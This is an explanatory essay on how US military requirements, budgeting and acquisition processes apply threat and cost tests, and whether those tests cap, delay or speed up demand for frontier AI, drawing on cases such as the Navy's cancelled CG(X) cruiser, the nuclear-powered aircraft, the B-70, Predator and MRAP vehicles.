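# How threat-based defense requirement processes shape state demand for frontier AI

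## What must a military show before it can buy something?

A defense requirements process is the procedure by which a military writes down what it needs and senior officials review and approve the statement. The approved statement is a requirement, and a US program must normally have one before it gets money. Two demands run through the process. Under the threat test, a purchase has to answer a named adversary capability or an operational danger. Under the cost test, it has to be worth its price against the alternatives. Pentagon rules use neither phrase; both are shorthand for demands spread over many documents. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.)

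The tests exist because weapons are expensive and easy to get wrong. The Army has worked on augmented-reality headgear for close combat for eight years, through three acquisition efforts. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that nearly 10,000 of the headsets do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

Militaries now also want frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time and the computing needed to train and run them. It is unclear whether the threat and cost tests cap, delay or speed up that demand. In the United States, which has the best documented process, the answer depends a good deal on how the process works in practice.

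### Three systems

A major US weapon passes through three systems, each with its own officials and its own calendar.

From 2003, the Pentagon set requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which it ordered abolished in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes how the system worked. A military service or agency, known as the sponsor, identified a need and drafted the requirements documents. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), a body of senior officers under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then decided whether to validate them.

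Money comes through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), a yearly cycle under the Deputy Secretary of Defense that produces the Pentagon's part of the president's budget request and a five-year spending plan. The acquisition system covers building and buying. A senior official, the milestone decision authority, must approve a program before it enters technology development (Milestone A), system development (Milestone B) and production (Milestone C).

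Under JCIDS, the steps ran in roughly the following order. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) describes them in more detail. Budgeting happens every year alongside the other steps.

| Step | What the sponsor needs | Who can stop or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | A report on what adversaries have and are likely to have | Defense Intelligence Agency, for the largest programs |
| Capability gap | An initial capabilities document on what the force cannot do | JROC |
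| Analysis of alternatives | A study comparing the effectiveness and lifetime cost of different solutions | The Pentagon's cost office; the milestone authority |
| Requirement | A capability development document with measures of performance | JROC; the milestone authority |
| Budget line | A place in the president's request, then an appropriation | Deputy Secretary; Congress |
| Contract | A price and terms that both sides accept | The service; the company; the milestone authority |

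The sponsor could ask for a faster review of an urgent need, meaning one where leaving the gap open would cause unacceptable loss of life or the failure of a critical mission. The aim was to develop the capability within two years.

### One radar

The Navy's Air and Missile Defense Radar went through this whole process. In the mid-2000s the Navy was worried about ballistic missiles and antiship cruise missiles arriving at the same time. In 2006 the JROC validated defense against both at once as a requirement that existing platforms did not sufficiently meet. The Navy then carried out an analysis of alternatives, in which analysts consulted the Office of Naval Intelligence, which supplies validated threat intelligence to Navy programs, and built scenarios with many kinds of simultaneous attack. They concluded in 2007 that defending against the hardest attacks required a very large radar on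 a larger, newly designed ship. The Navy planned to build up to 19 of these ships, a class of cruiser called the CG(X).

Navy officials told GAO that each cruiser would cost more than $6 billion (*Arleigh Burke Destroyers*, 2012). In January 2009 the Pentagon's acquisition office directed the Navy to plan for a ship based on one of its two existing destroyer designs, and to conduct a study to pick the hull. The Navy finished the study in about five months. It considered only radars of 14 feet or smaller because the older destroyer, the Arleigh Burke class, could not carry a larger one. It compared 16 combinations of ship, radar and combat system but worked out full costs for only four. A proper trade-off analysis shows how much more a buyer would pay for a little more capability. GAO found that the Navy could not do one because it had prices for only the least and most expensive versions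 of each ship.

The Navy also modeled fewer and less sophisticated missiles in the 2009 study than it had in 2007, and the Office of Naval Intelligence did not take an active part. An independent review panel judged the better radars "marginally adequate" against this weaker threat.

Navy officials offered two explanations for the difference between the studies. The later study covered 2015 to 2020 while the earlier one covered 2024 to 2030, and no single ship would have to face every threat in a battle. GAO replied that dividing the threats among ships might explain a smaller number of missiles but not less capable ones, since the Navy does not control what an enemy builds. The difference in dates is also a weak explanation, because by GAO's timeline the new destroyer would first be ready for use in 2023, three years after the later study's period ended.

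In April 2010 the Navy reaffirmed that the most demanding threats required a very large radar, but it chose a smaller one for the older destroyer and canceled the cruiser largely because of cost. Assuming a weaker threat let the cheaper ship meet the requirement. GAO found no documented reason for that assumption, so the motive is unknown.

The budget and contracts came next. The president's fiscal 2011 budget request confirmed that the rival Zumwalt class would be cut to three destroyers. The Department of Defense's *DDG 1000 SAR* (2011), a regular cost report to Congress, attributes the cut to the 2009 study. Meanwhile, the Navy was restarting production of the older destroyers. The shipyards' first bids exceeded its budget estimates, and it signed the first of those contracts more than a year late. According to O'Rourke's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2015), Congress did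 not receive the request for the first destroyer designed around the new radar until the fiscal 2016 budget. That was about nine years after the JROC had validated the gap.

### Where threat and cost enter

The rules on describing threats have since tightened, at least on paper. Under the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), program managers must describe the threat in the acquisition strategy, the analysis of alternatives, the requirement documents, the request for proposals and the test plan. They must project the threat at least ten years past the date when the system first becomes usable. For the Navy's destroyer, that would have meant projecting to at least 2033.

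The instruction also covers programs already under way. Managers track "critical intelligence parameters," the features of an adversary's forces on which the system's usefulness depends. They are supposed to plan and pay for upgrades before the adversary crosses the threshold for one of these parameters. If the adversary does so anyway, a steering board meets to decide on a response. This process mostly increases spending, because a growing threat is a reason to add to a program.

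Most programs need a threat report, but the milestone decision authority can waive the requirement, according to *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)* on the acquisition reference site AcqNotes.

Cost is considered at more points in the process and has more influence on the decision. The Pentagon's cost office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, guides analyses of alternatives, prepares or reviews cost estimates for the largest programs, and advises the department's leaders on what to fund. Congress then decides what to fund. It appropriates the regular defense budget, called the base budget, each year and sometimes adds one-time reconciliation money, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress can refuse to fund a program that every office in the Pentagon has approved, or fund one that none of them requested.

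### From enemies to capabilities

The budgeting system is the oldest of these arrangements. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set up its first version in 1961 to link strategic objectives with resources (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the Pentagon gave the system its current name in 2003.

In threat-based planning, a military chooses its forces to counter what particular adversaries have or are expected to have. For decades each service developed weapons this way, often with little regard for what the other services were doing. In the 1990s planners worked from the idea of two major regional wars. A senior official quoted in a 2001 military news story, DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*, thought that idea had been useful ten years earlier but had since become less useful.

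The Department of Defense made the change official that autumn, when its 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* adopted capabilities-based planning. Under this approach, a military chooses forces by the kinds of task they must perform, without tying each to one adversary. The department argued that nobody could know with confidence which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the means an enemy might use. JCIDS followed in 2003 on the same principle.

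*Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy*, a 2015 essay at USNI News, called capability-based planning "intellectually lazy and simple to execute" because it spared planners the work of studying an actual enemy. Practice also shifted back and forth between planning around capabilities and planning around threats. *Threats or Capabilities?*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that under Robert Gates, who became Defense Secretary in 2006, the Pentagon was unlikely to fund a weapon that nobody could match to a present or near-present danger.

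The threat test was always looser than its name suggests. Under JCIDS, a sponsor had to show a gap in what the force could do, but did not have to prove that a particular country would attack in a particular way. Intelligence about adversaries helped set how well the solution had to perform.

The JROC also rejected few proposals. GAO found in 2008 that it had validated virtually every proposal that had completed the process since 2003. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Breaking Defense in *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) that its members "never met a military service requirement they didn't like." In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, said the service vice chiefs backed each other's requirements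 in return for support for their own.

A high approval rate does not quite prove that the test is weak, because sponsors may have dropped their worst ideas before submitting them or rewritten them during review, and an approval count would miss both. But if they did, that was not enough to bring plans into line with funding. Between fiscal 2000 and 2007, the remaining cost of major weapon programs rose from about four times the annual funding available to almost six times. Programs therefore had to be rejected at a later stage, as the cruiser was because of its price.

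The process was reliably slow. GAO reported that validating a need took up to 10 months on average. William Greenwalt, another former Pentagon official, and co-author Dan Patt later wrote that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in the system.

### Why frontier AI fits badly

The paperwork is suited to a product with a known job. A radar detects missiles, and engineers can state in advance how far away it must detect them. A general-purpose model can translate, write code, summarize intelligence reports and do many things its makers did not plan for. A sponsor could propose it for dozens of capability gaps and still struggle to show that any one of them needs the best model on the market. Much of the military case for AI is about opportunities, but the Congressional Research Service noted a complaint that JCIDS analysts responded to reported gaps and did not look for opportunities.

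Governments paid for earlier military technologies and set their direction, but commercial industry funds and develops most AI, for civilian uses (Bowne 2023). For that doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Andrew Bowne, a US military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms. The firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting practices. They wanted quick awards and room to revise the product as they went, and they disliked fixed requirements.

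Timing is also a problem, because AI companies replace their leading models within months. A sponsor that waits 10 months for approval of a need may find that the model it had in mind is no longer the best one, and a threat projection ten years past first use covers more generations of AI than anyone can sensibly forecast. Computing infrastructure fits the existing process better, because a data center has a site, a power bill and a construction budget that a cost analyst can work with.

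### Cap, delay or speed up

A cap means the military buys less than it otherwise would have. The evidence would be a rejected requirement, a canceled program or a smaller order, with a record showing that the threat did not justify the purchase or that the price was too high. What happened to the money also matters. The cruiser is a real but partial case, because the Navy lost its preferred ship but kept a very large shipbuilding program. Nineteen cruisers at $6 billion each would have cost about $114 billion, and GAO estimated that the destroyer plan that replaced them would cost up to roughly $80 billion for as many as 43 ships.

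Delay means that the military gets the same thing later. The evidence for it is the dates when the sponsor asked, officials approved, and the system reached its users. A radar approved a year late is still much the same radar, but AI models improve so quickly that a year's delay could act as a cap on quality, unless the contract gives the military access to the newest models.

The tests speed up demand if a threat estimate causes a program to start earlier or be larger than it otherwise would. Evidence of this would be use of the urgent route, or a budget increase that officials justified by a new estimate of an adversary's activity. This effect is the hardest of the three to establish for AI because models improve and spread through civilian markets, so military spending on them might well have risen without any alarm about an adversary.

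Alternatively, the tests may make no difference, because leaders decide first and staff write the justification afterwards. GAO found such high approval rates that a validated requirement is very weak evidence that the threat and cost tests changed anything.

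## Why might the threat and cost tests limit demand for frontier AI?

The argument that these tests act as a cap has four premises:

1. Money follows requirements.
2. Requirements follow threats.
3. A threat implies a level of performance that is enough to deal with it.
4. Capability beyond that level has no sponsor, because no office can show a need for it.

If all four are true, a military will buy AI that is no better than its listed tasks require, however much the best models improve. It might still buy a lot of AI, but it would rarely pay extra for frontier models.

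Funding depends on requirements, at least for large weapons. Dillman's *DoD Operational Requirements* treats a sound answer to "Do we really need a new weapon system?" as a prerequisite for justifying a program to Congress. The link between funding and requirements is weaker for research, small purchases and anything Congress funds without being asked.

Requirements have been less closely tied to threats since the Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning, which weakens the argument somewhat. But planners who start from a task instead of an enemy still have to state how well the force must perform it, and that stated level of performance is enough to cap demand.

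### How much is enough?

The first people to talk about military requirements this way mostly wanted to spend more. At a Senate hearing in 1956, Barry Goldwater urged the Air Force to write down how many aircraft and people it needed and "let the money take care of itself."

Enthoven and Rowen (1961), analysts at the research organization RAND, used Goldwater's remark in *Defense Planning and Organization* to illustrate what they called the requirements approach. In their account, intelligence officers estimate what forces the enemy will have at some future date, planners calculate what it would take to defeat those forces, and the answer becomes the requirement. Cost serves only as a rough check on whether the country can afford it.

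They objected that the estimate is a single figure when it should be a range, and that the enemy may act differently than expected, perhaps because of what the United States builds. Planners who state the need as a quantity of hardware also rule out other ways of doing the job. More fundamentally, "There is nothing absolute about national security." Spending reduces insecurity but never eliminates it, so a government has to decide how much to spend, given the other uses for the money.

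Enthoven and Rowen also noticed that requirements were useful in budget fights. A service that calls its whole program necessary can portray any cut as a danger to the country. Used this way, a requirement sets a minimum for spending. It limits spending only if someone with power over the budget refuses to pay for anything beyond it, so the argument that requirements cap demand for frontier AI depends heavily on the cost test.

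Enthoven soon went to work for McNamara at the Pentagon. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971), a history of McNamara's budgeting system, is the classic statement of the reasoning used there and includes a chapter on "yardsticks of sufficiency." McNamara had used the title phrase in April 1963, when he said, "You have to make a judgment on how much is enough" (quoted in *PPBS to PPBE*, a later paper on the system).

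The judgment is about the next unit, and the rule is to keep buying capability until the expected loss averted by the next unit equals its cost. If *L(q)* is the expected loss with capability *q*, and *C(q)* is the cost of that capability, the next unit is worth buying as long as

*L(q) − L(q + 1) ≥ C(q + 1) − C(q)*

Expected loss is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $50 million, so a system that halves that chance is worth up to $25 million.

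Smith (2009), in *Military Spending*, applies the same principle to a whole defense budget. In theory, a government should increase spending until the extra security it buys is worth no more than what the money could achieve elsewhere, for example in health, education or lower taxes. Smith calls this a useful framework but says reality is messier, partly because of measurement problems.

The formula produces a limit if each extra unit averts less loss or costs more than the one before. Someone has to put a value on the losses to find where that limit is.

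### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A navy wants software that can identify ships in 10,000 satellite images a year with at least 95 percent accuracy. Model A reaches 95 percent for $10 million, and Model B reaches 97 percent for $60 million. Both meet the requirement, so the navy buys Model A because it is cheaper.

Then intelligence analysts conclude in a new estimate that a rival has become better at disguising its ships, and officials raise the requirement to 97 percent. A no longer meets it, so the navy chooses B and spends six times as much, although neither model has changed.

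Model C costs $300 million and is much more capable than A or B, but it is no better than B at identifying ships. Its advantage is in work that nobody has assigned to it, such as planning the fleet's supplies. No office has a requirement for C, so it is never compared with A and B. This kind of cap on demand is very hard to document because there is no rejection for historians to find.

The navy could apply the marginal formula instead of a fixed requirement. Model A makes 500 errors a year and Model B makes 300, so the navy would have to decide whether avoiding 200 errors a year is worth the extra $50 million.

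| Average cost of an error | Loss averted by choosing B over A | Extra cost of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20 million | $50 million | A |
| $300,000 | $60 million | $50 million | B |

A fixed requirement is a poor substitute for the calculation because it can be set too high or too low. If an error costs $100,000 and officials raise the requirement to 97 percent, the navy spends an extra $50 million to avert $20 million in losses. If an error costs $300,000 and the requirement stays at 95 percent, the navy buys too little.

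Real buyers also have worse numbers than these. Smith (2022) points out in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* that a military mainly wants to prevail in combat, which is difficult to measure in advance, so officials often use characteristics that are easier to quantify. An accuracy score is one such substitute measure, and a model that scores well enough may still perform inadequately in a war.

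Price estimates are unreliable too. Smith describes a "conspiracy of optimism," in which nobody has to conspire. Politicians want to announce a project, officers want the weapon, civil servants need to spend their budgets and companies want the contract, so they all have reasons to underestimate the cost. If they priced model B at $25 million, its extra cost would look like only $15 million, and the navy would buy it even when an error cost $100,000. They hope the project will be difficult to cancel by the time the true price emerges.

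The services have little reason to correct any of this. Enthoven and Rowen compared them to a college student who asks his father for money one project at a time and, with no fixed income to divide up, gains nothing by economizing. Similarly, a service that gave up a project had no assurance of getting the money for a better one. Budget officials therefore had to reject projects, but they lacked military expertise and tended to cut programs whose defenders seemed unsure. An experimental AI program could easily be cut for that reason, whatever its value, if its sponsor is honest about the uncertainty.

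### Absolute and relative needs

The weakest premise is that, for any given threat, some level of AI capability is enough. This holds for some jobs, where the need is absolute. For example, a military that uses AI to transcribe maintenance records needs transcripts that are accurate enough for its mechanics, even if a rival has better ones.

Other jobs are contests. A military that searches its own software for flaws wants to find them before an attacker does, so the value of its model depends on the attacker's model. This is a relative need. Suppose the rival's capability is *r* and planners want a lead of *m*. The requirement is then

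*q = r + m*

When analysts raise their estimate of *r*, the requirement rises by the same amount. If the rival plans in the same way, it also wants to lead by *m*, so that *r = q + m*. The two sides cannot both be ahead, so each purchase gives the other side a reason to buy more. The threat test then sets no fixed cap and becomes a source of demand. For AI, *r* is largely an uncertain estimate of what China has.

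The cost test still applies to a contest, because a lead can cost more than it is worth and a cheaper option may give the same protection. A military might disconnect a vulnerable system from the network instead of buying a better model to defend it. The first results of the marginal cost analysis of missile defense in *Star Wars* (Donohue, 1994) were very unfavorable to the technology available for near-term use. The analysis tempered enthusiasts' claims about the program and helped direct later research.

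A lower estimate of the rival should in principle reduce the requirement, as it did when the Navy assumed a weaker threat and gave up its cruiser. But a service that cannot keep the savings has little reason to look for evidence that the rival is weaker than it assumed.

The threat estimate may also be inflated. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* (1984), a review of three books on the Soviet military, discusses Andrew Cockburn's *The Threat*, which accused some US officials of greatly exaggerating Soviet strength to justify weapons they already wanted. Where that happens, the requirement comes first and the threat estimate is made to fit it.

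Most militaries want AI both for routine office work and for uses such as cyber operations, where being behind a rival is a serious disadvantage. A cap on demand for frontier AI is plausible for the office work, where AI only has to meet a fixed standard, but much less plausible for the other uses.

### Many small uses

Many small benefits can together justify buying a general-purpose model. Suppose that 40 offices would each get $2 million a year in benefits from model B. No single office could justify paying $60 million for it, but together they would gain $80 million a year. The model would have a sponsor if someone at headquarters added up these benefits.

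This is a good objection to the claim that a military will buy little AI, but a weaker one to the claim that it will not pay for the best model. If the cheaper model, A, would give each office $1.5 million in benefits, choosing the frontier model, B, adds only $500,000 per office. That is $20 million in total, well short of the extra $50 million that B costs. Small uses justify buying the frontier model only if many of them are too hard for the cheaper one or the price difference is small. A military that pays by usage can also limit the frontier model to the hard cases, buying some frontier AI but not enough for everyone.

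Enthoven and Rowen give another reason to think spare capability might find a sponsor. They valued having rival services "looking for business" and trying to take on new jobs, because an official is more likely to notice a gap if filling it would bring in money. An ambitious service might see model C as an opportunity and look for a requirement that fits it.

Some uses will also appear only after people have the technology. Smith notes that militaries often introduce new technologies before they really know how to use them, then take a long time to learn. A strict rule that the use must come first would screen out such technologies, though their frequent adoption suggests that militaries do not apply the rule very strictly.

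### Going around the process

Leaders can also set the tests aside. A paper from Senator Wicker's office argues that projects turn out better, cost less and finish sooner when a crisis arises and "the paper process is thrown out." Its examples include the mine-resistant vehicles the United States bought during the wars after the September 11 attacks. The paper contrasts them with programs that followed the peacetime process and performed poorly, such as the Zumwalt destroyer and a new control system for GPS satellites.

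An armored truck is much easier to build than a stealthy destroyer, so the comparison is not a fair test of the process. But it does show that leaders can bypass the process when they care enough. Such emergencies usually involve a very clear threat, so leaders are mainly skipping the cost test and the waiting. For frontier AI, this would mean the cap on demand is weakest when officials are most alarmed.

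### Demand pull and technology push

The cap argument assumes what economists call demand pull, in which a user has a problem and developers build something to solve it. Under technology push, engineers find that something is possible and people then look for uses. General-purpose AI is closer to technology push, at least for militaries, because companies develop the models mainly for civilian customers and the armed forces then work out what to do with them.

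Acquisition Talk's *Critiques of the DOD requirements process* (2018) argues that the Pentagon's budgeting system can fund a technology only to meet a stated requirement. The system is supposed to tie all funding to a single strategic plan, and the plan is coherent only if its requirements determine what each program builds. By this account, a promising technology with no place in the plan cannot get funding.

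In practice, the system has not always worked that way. The Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against a massed Soviet missile attack, won funding two decades after McNamara introduced the system. Norsk Luftvern's *From Threat-Pull to Technology-Push* (2026), an essay on air defense, calls the Initiative the clearest case of technology push in the century. The Soviet missiles were real, but the plan relied on technologies that did not exist, some of which contradicted the physics and engineering of the time. A program can therefore respond to a real threat even when enthusiasm for a technology determines its design.

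The marginal formula is also harder to apply to new technology. *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation* (Lofgren 2018) reproduces a figure from a 1972 federal commission on procurement, in which performance gains level off as more money goes into one technology. Eventually the next improvement is not worth the price. A new technology starts another curve, and nobody knows its shape yet. In the invented example, going from 95 to 97 percent is a step along a known curve, while model C's planning ability starts a new one.

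Although Enthoven and Rowen were interested in costs, they did not want to apply a strict test to research. Neil McElroy, then Defense Secretary, had said that the way to avoid waste was "to think it through right at the very beginning." They replied that work anyone could think through at the start would not be research. They favored competing and even duplicate projects, and warned against large programs that gain powerful defenders before the main uncertainties are resolved. Applied to AI, this approach would favor cheap trials of several models over one very large early commitment, which would limit the size of the first purchase but not the quality of the model.

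States also buy weapons for reasons other than push and pull. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) compared strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations of the major US weapons decisions under Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. His economic explanation has two parts. Under the "follow-on" imperative, a company finishing one large contract gets another, which keeps its production line busy. Under the "bail-out" imperative, a company in financial trouble gets a contract that rescues it.

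This explained many decisions but did not easily fit the program to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Strategic and bureaucratic explanations seemed more plausible for that program. Kurth concluded that no single theory was sufficient. *The Many Lines of Defense*, a later article on the same question, also rejects strategic need as a direct explanation and describes a shifting balance among companies, the military services and legislators.

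If Kurth is right, the cap argument leaves out much of what drives purchases, because a company's need for work can keep a program going after the threat has faded. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. An AI company with many civilian customers depends less on the next military contract than a shipyard does, so the follow-on imperative should be weaker for models than for weapons. It could be stronger for contractors that build computing centers or software solely for the military.

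These causes are also hard to tell apart afterwards. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* found that several explanations could account for the Soviet deployment of the SS-20, a medium-range nuclear missile. Frontier AI purchases will often have the same problem. A threat assessment, a military service that wants a new mission and a company that wants the sale may all contribute to a contract, but the official justification may mention only the assessment.

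## When have these tests stopped or slowed a new technology?

The best evidence that the threat and cost tests can limit demand comes from programs where officials applied the tests to a new technology and recorded their reasons. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy turned down two advanced bombers. Decades later, the services showed little interest in a surveillance drone and a blast-resistant truck until the Pentagon's civilian leaders pushed for both.

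| Technology | Threat or danger | Cheaper alternative | Who enforced or overrode the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Soviet Union in general | Missiles and ordinary bombers | Eisenhower and Kennedy enforced them | No flight after 15 years and about $1 billion |
| B-70 bomber | Soviet Union | Missiles and existing bombers | Kennedy and McNamara enforced them | Two experimental aircraft |
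| Predator drone | Poor battlefield surveillance | None that did the same job | Pentagon civilians went around them | Use in Bosnia, then wide adoption |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | Roadside bombs in Iraq | Existing vehicles, with weak protection from below | Gates overrode the services | Mass production after years of waiting |

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In May 1946 the Air Force hired the Fairchild company to find out whether a nuclear reactor could power an aircraft. Such a plane could in principle stay in the air far longer than one that burned ordinary fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear technology, paid for the reactor work, and the Air Force paid for most of the rest. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) put the total cost at $1,040 million by June 1961, by which time nobody had built a prototype or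 flown an aircraft on nuclear power.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a requirement for the aircraft in March 1951. Two years later the National Security Council decided to eliminate the program as "not required from the viewpoint of national security." A Pentagon official then told Congress that the Joint Chiefs' requirement was still valid and that only the budget had changed. The requirement had not protected the program's funding, but the program survived on money left over from earlier years.

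In March 1955 the Air Force issued a more ambitious requirement, for a nuclear-powered bomber that could reach any target in the world, cruise at nine-tenths of the speed of sound or faster, and fly at supersonic speed near the target. The first aircraft were supposed to enter service in 1963. Engineers found that the available reactor materials would make the plane too heavy and its supersonic range too short, and the Pentagon canceled this version after a meeting with Eisenhower in December 1956.

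After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, a congressional subcommittee told Eisenhower that a nuclear-powered aircraft was now more urgent, although a satellite was poor evidence of a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber. In early 1958 General Electric, which was developing one of the American engines, examined an engine design published in a Soviet book. The company thought the data looked realistic but found no evidence that anyone was building the engine. Eisenhower refused to speed up the program that February because he thought an early demonstration flight would take effort away from developing a useful military aircraft.

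By June 1959 the Joint Chiefs could no longer state a requirement for the aircraft, though they still wanted flight tests. The Pentagon's research director opposed an early flight but did not think a cost study could settle the matter. He thought that the aircraft could not perform important missions before about 1970 and that nobody could foresee the military situation then, so studies based on 1959 requirements could not prove that it would be useless.

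Kennedy ended the program in March 1961. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he called the possibility of a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote" and said canceling the program would avoid spending at least another $1 billion just to reach the first experimental flight. More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the project, and Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers.

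The tests repeatedly disrupted this program for years before stopping it. GAO listed eight successive objectives between April 1952 and March 1961, and found that the government had spent about $17 million on facilities that it hardly used or never used for their intended purpose. GAO did not examine whether each change was justified, so its review cannot show whether steadier support would have produced a useful aircraft.

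### The B-70

Kennedy used the same message to cut back the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. The Air Force had been planning it since 1953, and Eisenhower had already turned it down, according to Time's *What's in a Name?*.

Kennedy did not think the B-70 bomber had enough advantages over a much cheaper missile, or over an existing B-52 carrying a new missile called Skybolt, to justify the $358 million in the January budget. The B-70 would not be available in large numbers until well after 1965, and by then the United States expected to have many long-range missiles. It was also extremely expensive, and it was easier to destroy on the ground and more vulnerable in the air than a missile.

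Kennedy asked for $220 million instead, enough to continue with a small number of prototypes. He wanted to keep the option of building the bomber because he was still unsure how well the planned missile force would work. Even the reduced program would cost $1.3 billion by 1967, $1.4 billion less than under the previous plan. Meanwhile, he requested $1.34 billion in new spending authority over several years, mainly to build more submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The cost test capped spending on the bomber while spending on one of its rivals increased.

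The Air Force tried again with the RS-70, a reconnaissance and strike version. Time reported that the Air Force wanted 150 by 1970, at a cost of about $10 billion. Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, tried to direct the administration to spend extra money on it, but backed down after McNamara promised to study the aircraft again and to spend some of the money if the technology advanced faster than expected.

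The Air Force ended up with two B-70s, which it used as experimental aircraft. Time magazine later wrote that McNamara agreed to build them because of congressional pressure, but Kennedy had proposed prototypes in his 1961 message, before Vinson's fight over the RS-70.

### Requirements beyond the available technology

In *Flying Blind* (1992), a history of US strategic bomber programs after the Second World War, Michael Brown argues that the Air Force usually started these programs because of strategic concerns, and he gives less weight to bureaucratic and commercial interests. But he blames many of the later delays, cost increases and performance problems on the Air Force's decisions to set requirements well beyond existing technology and then to overlap development with production to save time.

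The nuclear-powered bomber fits this account well. Two Air Force review groups concluded in 1957 that nobody could meet the 1955 requirement with existing technology, yet the Air Force did not formally replace that requirement until November 1960. The government also prepared for flight before it had a suitable reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission spent about $8 million on an engine test building in Idaho, which it finished in 1959, and by October 1962 had used it only for incidental storage.

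An overambitious requirement can therefore start a program and later contribute to its cancellation. The threat seems to justify very high performance, but trying to reach it raises the price and delays delivery, which gives a cheaper rival time to catch up. A military buying an existing AI model can avoid some of this by trying the model before writing the requirement. It would face the same problem again if officials demanded reliability that no available model could reach.

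### Predator

No military service had a requirement for the Predator drone. The 1991 Gulf War had exposed serious weaknesses in aerial surveillance of the battlefield, and in 1993 a new Pentagon reconnaissance office set its own requirement for an affordable drone. *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz, 2016) describes what happened next. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization, produced the study for the Pentagon.

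The office used a new procedure called an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, in which the Pentagon bought a few examples of a system built mostly from mature technology and let military users try them before anyone wrote a full requirement. General Atomics enlarged a drone it already made to create the Predator, and delivered a demonstrator in six months. The company worked under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract that avoided almost all the usual acquisition rules and is also used in today's fast purchasing routes. Predators were flying over Bosnia about a year after the first flight.

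Commanders who had used the drone then asked for more. The Air Force took over the program, which became a regular major acquisition in 2006. The total purchase was 248 systems for $3.3 billion.

Van Atta and colleagues argued that nobody could have specified the requirement in advance because users did not know what a drone like the Predator could do. They also thought the Air Force probably would not have pursued it without outside pressure. The absence of any service requirement supports that judgment, but there is no way to observe what the Air Force would have done, so the case provides no measured delay. Bypassing the process also had drawbacks. Pentagon testers found early Predators deficient in reliability, documentation and support for pilot training.

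Global Hawk, a larger drone that flew much higher, began in a similar way, but its only firm requirement was a price of $10 million per aircraft in 1994 dollars. Developers could trade away performance to meet it. This cost test did not last. Soon after the program passed a formal development milestone in March 2001, the Air Force decided to put more types of sensor on each aircraft. The payload grew from 2,000 to 3,000 pounds, which required an essentially new and larger plane. Drezner and Leonard (2002), in *Innovative Development*, found that many of the difficulties in moving Global Hawk into the regular process came from its original acquisition strategy.

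### Mine-resistant vehicles

Other countries, including South Africa and Israel, had used vehicles designed to survive mine blasts since the 1970s. US commanders in Iraq began asking for better protection against roadside bombs in June 2003. A Marine force there submitted a formal urgent request for mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the Marine Corps did not act on it. The first substantial orders, for 144 vehicles, came 21 months after that request. In March 2007, the Army and Marine Corps were still describing the vehicles to Congress as an unfunded requirement.

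Defense Secretary Robert Gates made mine-resistant ambush protected (MRAP) vehicles the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase in May 2007. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved 7,774 of them that month and raised the total to 15,374 by September. Manufacturers had produced 6,935 by March 2008. As Senator Wicker's office said, leaders threw out the paper process, but only after the formal request had waited more than two years.

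The threat was clear, since roadside bombs caused more casualties than anything else early in the war. Van Atta and colleagues think one likely reason for the delay was that officials expected the war to end quickly, after which the military would have little use for a large fleet of heavy trucks.

The officials were wrong about the war, but their concerns about the trucks were partly justified. The program spent $40.9 billion on 26,552 vehicles, and the military later had at least 13,000 more than it needed. The program office credited the vehicles with saving as many as 40,000 lives. Other researchers dispute that figure, though Van Atta and colleagues were confident that the vehicles prevented a substantial number of casualties. A stricter cost test in 2007 might have reduced the surplus, but it could also have prolonged a delay that was already leading to deaths.

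### When does a program get canceled?

The two bombers suggest that leaders cancel a new technology when another system can do the same job. The Navy's cruiser, which gave way to an older type of destroyer, is consistent with this. So is the B-1 bomber, which President Carter canceled in 1977. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* reports that Carter turned to air-launched cruise missiles to offset the loss, while the Pentagon kept testing four prototypes in case it later needed the bomber.

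The Future Combat System, an Army program to develop a family of networked vehicles and other equipment, is a harder case because no single rival did the whole job. Gates canceled it after the Army had spent more than $10 billion with little hope of getting the promised capabilities. The Stryker, an armored vehicle that the Army had bought as a temporary solution, took over part of the system's role. Technical failure can apparently be enough to end a program when the military has a tolerable fallback.

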